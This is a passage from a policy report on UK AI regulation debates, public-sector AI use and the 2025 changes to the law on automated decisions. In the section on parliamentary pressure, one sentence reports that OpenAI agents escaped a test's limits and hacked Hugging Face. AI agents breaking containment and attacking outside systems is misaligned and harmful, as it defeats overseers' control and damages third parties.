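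Her evidence was mainly about what people say stops them from using AI. In a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reported an earlier government review's "early findings" that legal gaps might expose business users to risks they didn't fully understand and so discourage adoption.

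Parker also wrote that many police forces had lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without a legal framework. That seems to conflict with Marcus's complaint that facial recognition was spreading faster than anyone could govern it. Both could be true if some forces adopted the technology while others waited, but then regulation would lead more forces to use it, which not all of the Institute's supporters would welcome.

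None of this proves that adoption would rise after a law passed. Clear rules on who pays might reassure insurers, but heavier liability could also raise prices or lead a developer to withhold a product. Elle Smith (2026) made a version of this objection in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article in the online magazine UnHerd. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The gap between the UK and the EU is only four points, though, and the UK had delays without an AI act. On these numbers, regulation seems to have a real but modest effect on releases, and they don't measure whether any buyers gained confidence.

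### The government's case for waiting

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said in January 2025 that the UK would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". In early December his technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" and said she preferred to identify particular areas that needed rules. The government also favoured sandboxes, in which businesses test new products under controlled conditions with exemptions from some regulations.

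There are good reasons for this, since a law written for one generation of models may fit the next badly, and a sandbox lets regulators see a product in use before they write permanent rules for it. Seeing the product in use also addresses part of the Institute's complaint about laboratory tests. But sandboxes don't give a buyer or regulator the right to examine the underlying model, and Parker argued that without regulation nobody could do the testing and understanding that Starmer had promised.

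Birtwistle rejected the idea that the government didn't know enough to act, saying that discrimination by automated systems, for instance, was already well documented. He accepted that there was less evidence about extreme risks, such as those to critical infrastructure, but thought it sensible to prepare for them. The weaker evidence is a slight difficulty for supporters of the promised bill, since extreme risks are one of the main reasons to single out the most powerful models.

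By autumn 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and Kanishka Narayan was AI minister, with the right to attend Cabinet. On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that the UK lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

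John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from its owners, which is not a ban. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models built in the UK, and people in the UK mostly use models from abroad.

Narayan hadn't ruled out legislation altogether. He told the chair of the Commons business committee in a letter on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

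### Pressure from Parliament in 2026

The voluntary system became harder to defend in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

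On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard from Birtwistle, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, whose members come from both Houses, called for an AI bill and objected that developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. The committee's official summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), lists duties at every stage of the supply chain, bans on some uses and prior approval for other, high-risk uses. It also proposes a single independent regulator, whereas the Institute's 2024 plans relied more on AISI and existing sector regulators.

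The overlap with the Institute's views is large, but Birtwistle was one witness in an inquiry with ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. His evidence shows that the Institute took part, but not that it changed the outcome.

MPs on the business committee came to the subject from economic growth and security. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, they praised AISI's expertise but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, reports of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in UK safeguards, including:

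- no definition of acceptable risk
- no statutory powers of access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- inadequate rules on liability and redress

They also accepted that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it, which is close to Parker's argument. Their proposals went beyond a single AI bill and included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

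The government had already tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow.

Smith read the clause much more broadly. She wrote that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever in the world it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. She objected that the government had introduced these powers late in the bill's passage, leaving Parliament little time to examine them. She also objected that the UK depends on American and Chinese models, whose makers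 might respond by delaying releases.

On Smith's reading, the clause would give ministers some of the powers over developers that the Institute has wanted since 2024. But the powers would come through a cyber security law, which would probably not cover a discriminatory recruitment tool or a bad medicines app, and they would belong to ministers rather than an independent regulator.

The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November but still hadn't appeared on 1 December, when ten campaigners and researchers sent Burnham Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They asked for a bill with duties across the AI lifecycle, bans on uses incompatible with human rights and an independent oversight body, with no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. They also wanted the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Big Brother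 Watch, Privacy International and the Public Law Project were among the organisations represented, but the Ada Lovelace Institute was not.

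## What do they say about AI in public services and automated decisions?

While the AI bill stalled, the government went ahead with putting AI into public services. In June 2025 Parliament also relaxed the law on automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes decisions about people with no meaningful human involvement. The Institute opposed that change. It has had more success arguing that the government is buying AI tools without good evidence that they save money or improve services, and MPs came to a similar view in 2026.

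### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* at ministers' request. It came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, 16 of them about how the state should use and buy AI.

Clifford called his method "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials would look for problems that AI might solve, then build or buy quick prototypes, evaluate them and publish the results. Successful pilots would get central funding and senior backing to spread to other organisations. Small purchases would face few checks, and larger ones would face more. Evaluation was part of the plan from the start, and the Institute mostly disputes how well the government has done it.

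Clifford also wanted public data to be used to develop AI. A new National Data Library would offer researchers and companies at least five valuable public datasets. He told officials to weigh privacy and public trust when choosing them, and to consider synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones) for the most sensitive datasets.

The UK government accepted nearly everything the same day. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), it promised "strong privacy-preserving safeguards" for the library but didn't describe them. It answered six data recommendations in a row with the same promise to explore the idea and give details later. It also said it would explore giving data to AI companies it chose as partners.

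Marcus's response was fairly mild. In ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs*, she said people had "nuanced and often strong views on the use of their data", particularly in health. She said past backlash against medical data sharing meant the government "must continue to think carefully" about when the public would accept it. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) also quoted her as saying AI in the public sector would have "real-world impacts on people".

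England has had at least two such backlashes. In 2016 the NHS abandoned care.data, a scheme to pool patient records, and in 2021, after patients and doctors objected, it postponed another plan to collect GP records.

Marcus gave more detail in evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 14 October 2025. According to the official UK Parliament transcript, MPs began with digital identity, which the Institute hadn't studied, so she drew on its work on AI and Covid technology. She said trust depended on what a technology was for, who ran it, how they ran it and how the state had treated people in the past. The chair asked whether she was overestimating people's reluctance, given how much Tesco knows about its customers through Clubcard. Marcus replied that she could leave Clubcard after a data breach but couldn't leave a public service.

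She also said that adequate regulation wouldn't be enough to make people trust a technology. She thought the UK had probably had some of the best rules for Covid technology, but that trust had still gone up and down. This usefully corrects the Institute's usual argument that law would build confidence in AI.

### The government's account of the first year

The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reports that ministers had met 38 of the 50 commitments by 29 January 2026. Some of the original commitments were only to "scope" or "explore" something, so meeting one didn't always produce a working service.

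The government and the charitable foundation Wellcome had committed up to £600 million to a Health Data Research Service, a secure single point of access to regional and national health datasets. Marcus had told MPs that people care about which companies may use the records and who profits from them. Good security should make leaks less likely, but it doesn't determine either of these.

Most of the figures for public services showed how widely AI was used, not what it achieved. AI had helped to read 2.4 million chest X-rays, a third of the NHS total, and 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities had access to Minute, a tool that writes up meetings. Kendall said in her foreword that AI was halving treatment time for stroke patients, but she cited no study.

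### How the law on automated decisions changed

The earlier rule was Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main UK data protection law. It banned automated decisions that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, with three exceptions:

- the decision was necessary for a contract with the person
- another law authorised it
- the person had given explicit consent

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) became law on 19 June 2025. Section 80 replaced Article 22 with new articles that permit most automated decisions. An organisation must still give people information about the decision and let them make their case, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

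Stricter limits still apply to "special category" data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation using it for an automated decision needs either explicit consent, or a contract or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026) notes that the government brought the main reforms into force on 5 February 2026 with minimal notice.

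Suppose Priya applies online for a £6,000 loan and the lender's software refuses her within seconds, based on her income, address and repayment record. Article 22 allowed such a refusal only if an exception applied. The lender would probably have argued that automation was necessary for the contract, or asked for her explicit consent on the form. If neither exception applied, someone with the power to change the result had to consider her application before the lender refused it. If one did, Priya could still ask for a human review and contest the refusal.

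Under the new rules, the lender doesn't need an exception. Priya has similar rights to challenge the refusal, but nobody at the lender has to look at her case unless she uses them.

The practical difference may be small for loans, because many lenders could already use the contract exception. It is larger for an organisation with no contract to rely on, such as a council deciding on a hardship payment. The council used to need consent or a law authorising the automated decision, but now it needs neither unless the decision uses special category data. A disability benefit claim that relies on medical evidence would still fall under the stricter rules.

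### Why the Institute objected

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025), written for MPs examining the bill that March, argued that the change moved the burden from the organisation to the individual. A lender once had to justify automating a decision, whereas now the applicant has to realise that something has gone wrong and complain. The Institute also expected organisations to take a permission with safeguards less seriously than a ban.

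The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that officials had first drafted these provisions for a previous bill, before ChatGPT was released. Since then, cheap AI tools had spread automated decisions into areas such as recruitment, which has no regulator of its own.

The Institute's best point was that people should get a personalised explanation of a decision. The existing law entitled them to general information about how a system worked, and independent legal analysis had found that this wasn't enough to mount a legal challenge. The new text required "information about" the decision. A personalised explanation might tell Priya that two missed payments had counted most against her and that without them she would have got the loan. She could then check whether she had missed them.

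It also asked for notice before and after an automated decision, a response to challenges within a month, and reviewers with the competence and authority to change the outcome. These requests were modest, and most would have left the government's new permission in place.

The case for human review is less straightforward. The Institute cited a study in which people were 7 per cent more likely to support automated decisions if a human was involved, but acknowledged in a footnote that the same study found human involvement generally made the decisions less accurate. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, which also criticised the bill, conceded that reviewers may lack the time or technical knowledge to do the job properly.

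The Institute's examples of harm came from abroad. Italy's data protection authority had ruled against Deliveroo's automated management of more than 8,000 riders, and a Dutch court had ruled against Uber and Ola over how they allocated work to drivers. These cases show that software can control people's access to work and that legal limits can be enforced, but not how often automated decisions in Britain are wrong.

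### The case for the change, and what Parliament did

Maclean, Crawford and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the government wanted to give businesses more flexibility while keeping safeguards. They also quoted the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, as calling the change "a good balance".

The trade association techUK supported it too. Its *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* argued that most automated decisions are low-risk, and gave faster logins and initial credit checks as examples. But Article 22 only covered decisions with significant effects, so it probably never restricted faster logins. Credit checks are a better example of what the reform allows, but Priya might not consider her credit check low-risk.

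Ministers also gained a power to specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. They said technology and people's expectations were changing, and regulations are quicker to update than an Act. The Institute worried that a future minister could use the power to approve systems that no human could realistically influence. It wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to publish guidance on the term instead.

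In the House of Lords, the Institute was one of at least nine organisations that shared concerns about the clause, according to a post by the peer Holmes. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records that another peer proposed deleting the clause. Parliament kept the clause and the central change from a ban to a permission.

The Institute was also concerned that companies could scrape personal data to train AI and call it scientific research. Peers added a public-interest test for research, but the final Act doesn't apply one to research in general.

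Much now depends on the regulator, the commissioner's office, which planned to publish new guidance on automated decisions in spring 2026, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Priya's right to human intervention will give her little protection if a reviewer can satisfy the law by glancing at her score and confirming it.

### How councils buy AI

The Institute has also studied how public bodies choose and buy goods and services, mostly in local government, and has reviewed the procurement guidance available to councils. Marcus told MPs that the guidance was "mixed at best", with definitions that varied between documents. The new procurement law doesn't mention AI. Councils also deal with a small number of suppliers who know far more about the products than the councils do, and it often isn't clear what the councils are buying.

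The Institute therefore called for a national taskforce, a step Marcus said was unusual for it. The taskforce would set common aims for AI across council services, draw up model contracts and better ways of checking products, and consult the people affected. It would also look at regulation, including councils' liability.

A review of guidance can show that councils get confusing advice, but not how many have bought bad systems as a result. A taskforce could also become one more source of guidance. Model contracts seem the most useful part of the proposal, because a small council could use them without hiring AI specialists.

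The government has changed how it buys AI. Its January 2026 update listed faster tenders, a single point of contact for companies and a new commercial strategy. These should help suppliers, including start-ups, sell to the state, but they do less for councils that can't tell whether a product works.

Suppliers' power has since become a bigger political issue. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reported that the Commons science committee wanted the government to use a 2027 break clause in the NHS's data platform contract with the US company Palantir. The contract is much larger than most that councils sign, but it raises the same worry about depending on a few suppliers.

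### Genomic prediction and care records

In a report with the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the Institute examined AI-powered genomic health prediction, which estimates from people's DNA how likely they are to develop particular diseases. The Institute summarised the report as concluding that the NHS shouldn't roll this out widely yet, which leaves room for research and limited uses.

The Institute's 2026 work on AI transcription in social care dealt with tools already in use. These tools record conversations and turn them into notes, which can save staff a lot of typing. In October 2025, Marcus told MPs that one tool, which the Institute was helping a council evaluate as part of this work, had invented an episode in which a client had suicidal intentions.

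A mistake like that could affect decisions about someone's care long after the meeting. Marcus said it was hard to weigh general time savings against such serious errors, which might lead to a legal challenge. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, and human note-takers also make mistakes. A fair test would compare AI and human notes with recordings of the same meetings and count serious errors separately from minor ones.

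The case also complicates her earlier praise for speech-to-text as AI that serves the public good. Transcribing speech is a fairly narrow task, but a tool that also summarises the conversation has more chances to introduce false information. Minute, the government's own meeting tool, produces summaries too, and the government plans to offer it to all local authorities.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested that nobody could really test a system whose answers vary. Marcus disagreed, saying that testers can ask it the same question 1,000 times and see how the answers differ, though a council might not have the technical skill to do this. She thought generative AI could save time in drafting replies to the public if someone had time to check them, but that it would never be suitable for some high-risk uses.

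### Does AI save the government money?

The MP Adam Thompson asked Marcus how convinced she was by the government's claims about AI. She had just restated the claim that AI would solve all productivity problems when the chair said, "I think we got the answer."

Part of her objection was that "AI" covers very different things. *Learn fast and build things* (2025) reviewed six years of the Institute's work on the public sector, including some 30 reports. Marcus said people were often so vague about what they meant by AI that they couldn't learn from each other's projects. She also said, and later repeated on Bluesky, that successes with narrow tools don't justify spending on generative AI. A system's success at spotting lung cancer on X-rays is very little evidence that a council's chatbot will answer questions about council tax correctly.

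Three months later, in the government's January 2026 update, Starmer promised to expand "proven AI tools" ranging from diagnostics to planning and digital assistants. The NHS had used AI on millions of scans, but the government had only recently invited bids for its tool to help planners make decisions.

Her point that pilots don't fix old computer systems or poor data is well supported outside the Institute. According to Government Transformation's *Government’s digital deficit revealed*, an official review found outdated systems made up almost a third of central government's IT. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the same committee that staff might gain more from working wi-fi and laptops that didn't take 30 minutes to start.

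The best-known figure for time saved comes from a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, with 20,000 civil servants. Marcus gave it as 20 minutes a day, although the government published 26. She criticised the figure for relying on participants' own estimates, which are unreliable. She preferred an evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, in which researchers also watched people do tasks. As she described it, Copilot helped with some tasks but made data analysis in Excel and work in PowerPoint worse, and the evaluators didn't find that saving time made staff more productive.

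Marcus said she didn't think there was any evidence for the general savings figures, but her claim goes a little too far. Even if participants had overestimated their savings by a factor of two, 13 minutes a day across 20,000 people would still be more than 4,000 hours a day. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on the price of the licences and what people did with the time. Wrigley said that in local government he had seen AI save weeks or months of work summarising public comments on planning documents.

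She also cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which only 5 per cent of companies that had integrated AI saw revenue grow faster. That finding isn't much help in judging public services, which mostly aren't trying to raise revenue. The Copilot evaluations are more relevant, but they tested 2024 software. AI has improved a lot since then, so a repeat might find larger gains, but even a better model can't use records that a department has lost or entered wrongly.

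The government's largest claim was that digital technology, including AI, could save the public sector £45 billion a year. Davies said ministers hadn't published a breakdown. The committee's chair said officials had told her that the calculation assumed every routine task could be automated. Departments' own plans included efficiency savings of about £8 billion or £9 billion, only some of which depended on AI.

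The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026) on 3 June 2026. MPs dismissed the government's claim of £45 billion in digital savings as "minister-led hype", according to WireByte's *UK Parliament Committee Criticizes Government's £45 Billion Digital Savings Claims* (2026). They also found that the government lacked a detailed, measurable plan for digital services, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the report, *Rewiring the state* (2026). Ian Murray, the minister responsible, had told Parliament in March about a new roadmap for digital government, but it evidently hadn't satisfied the MPs.
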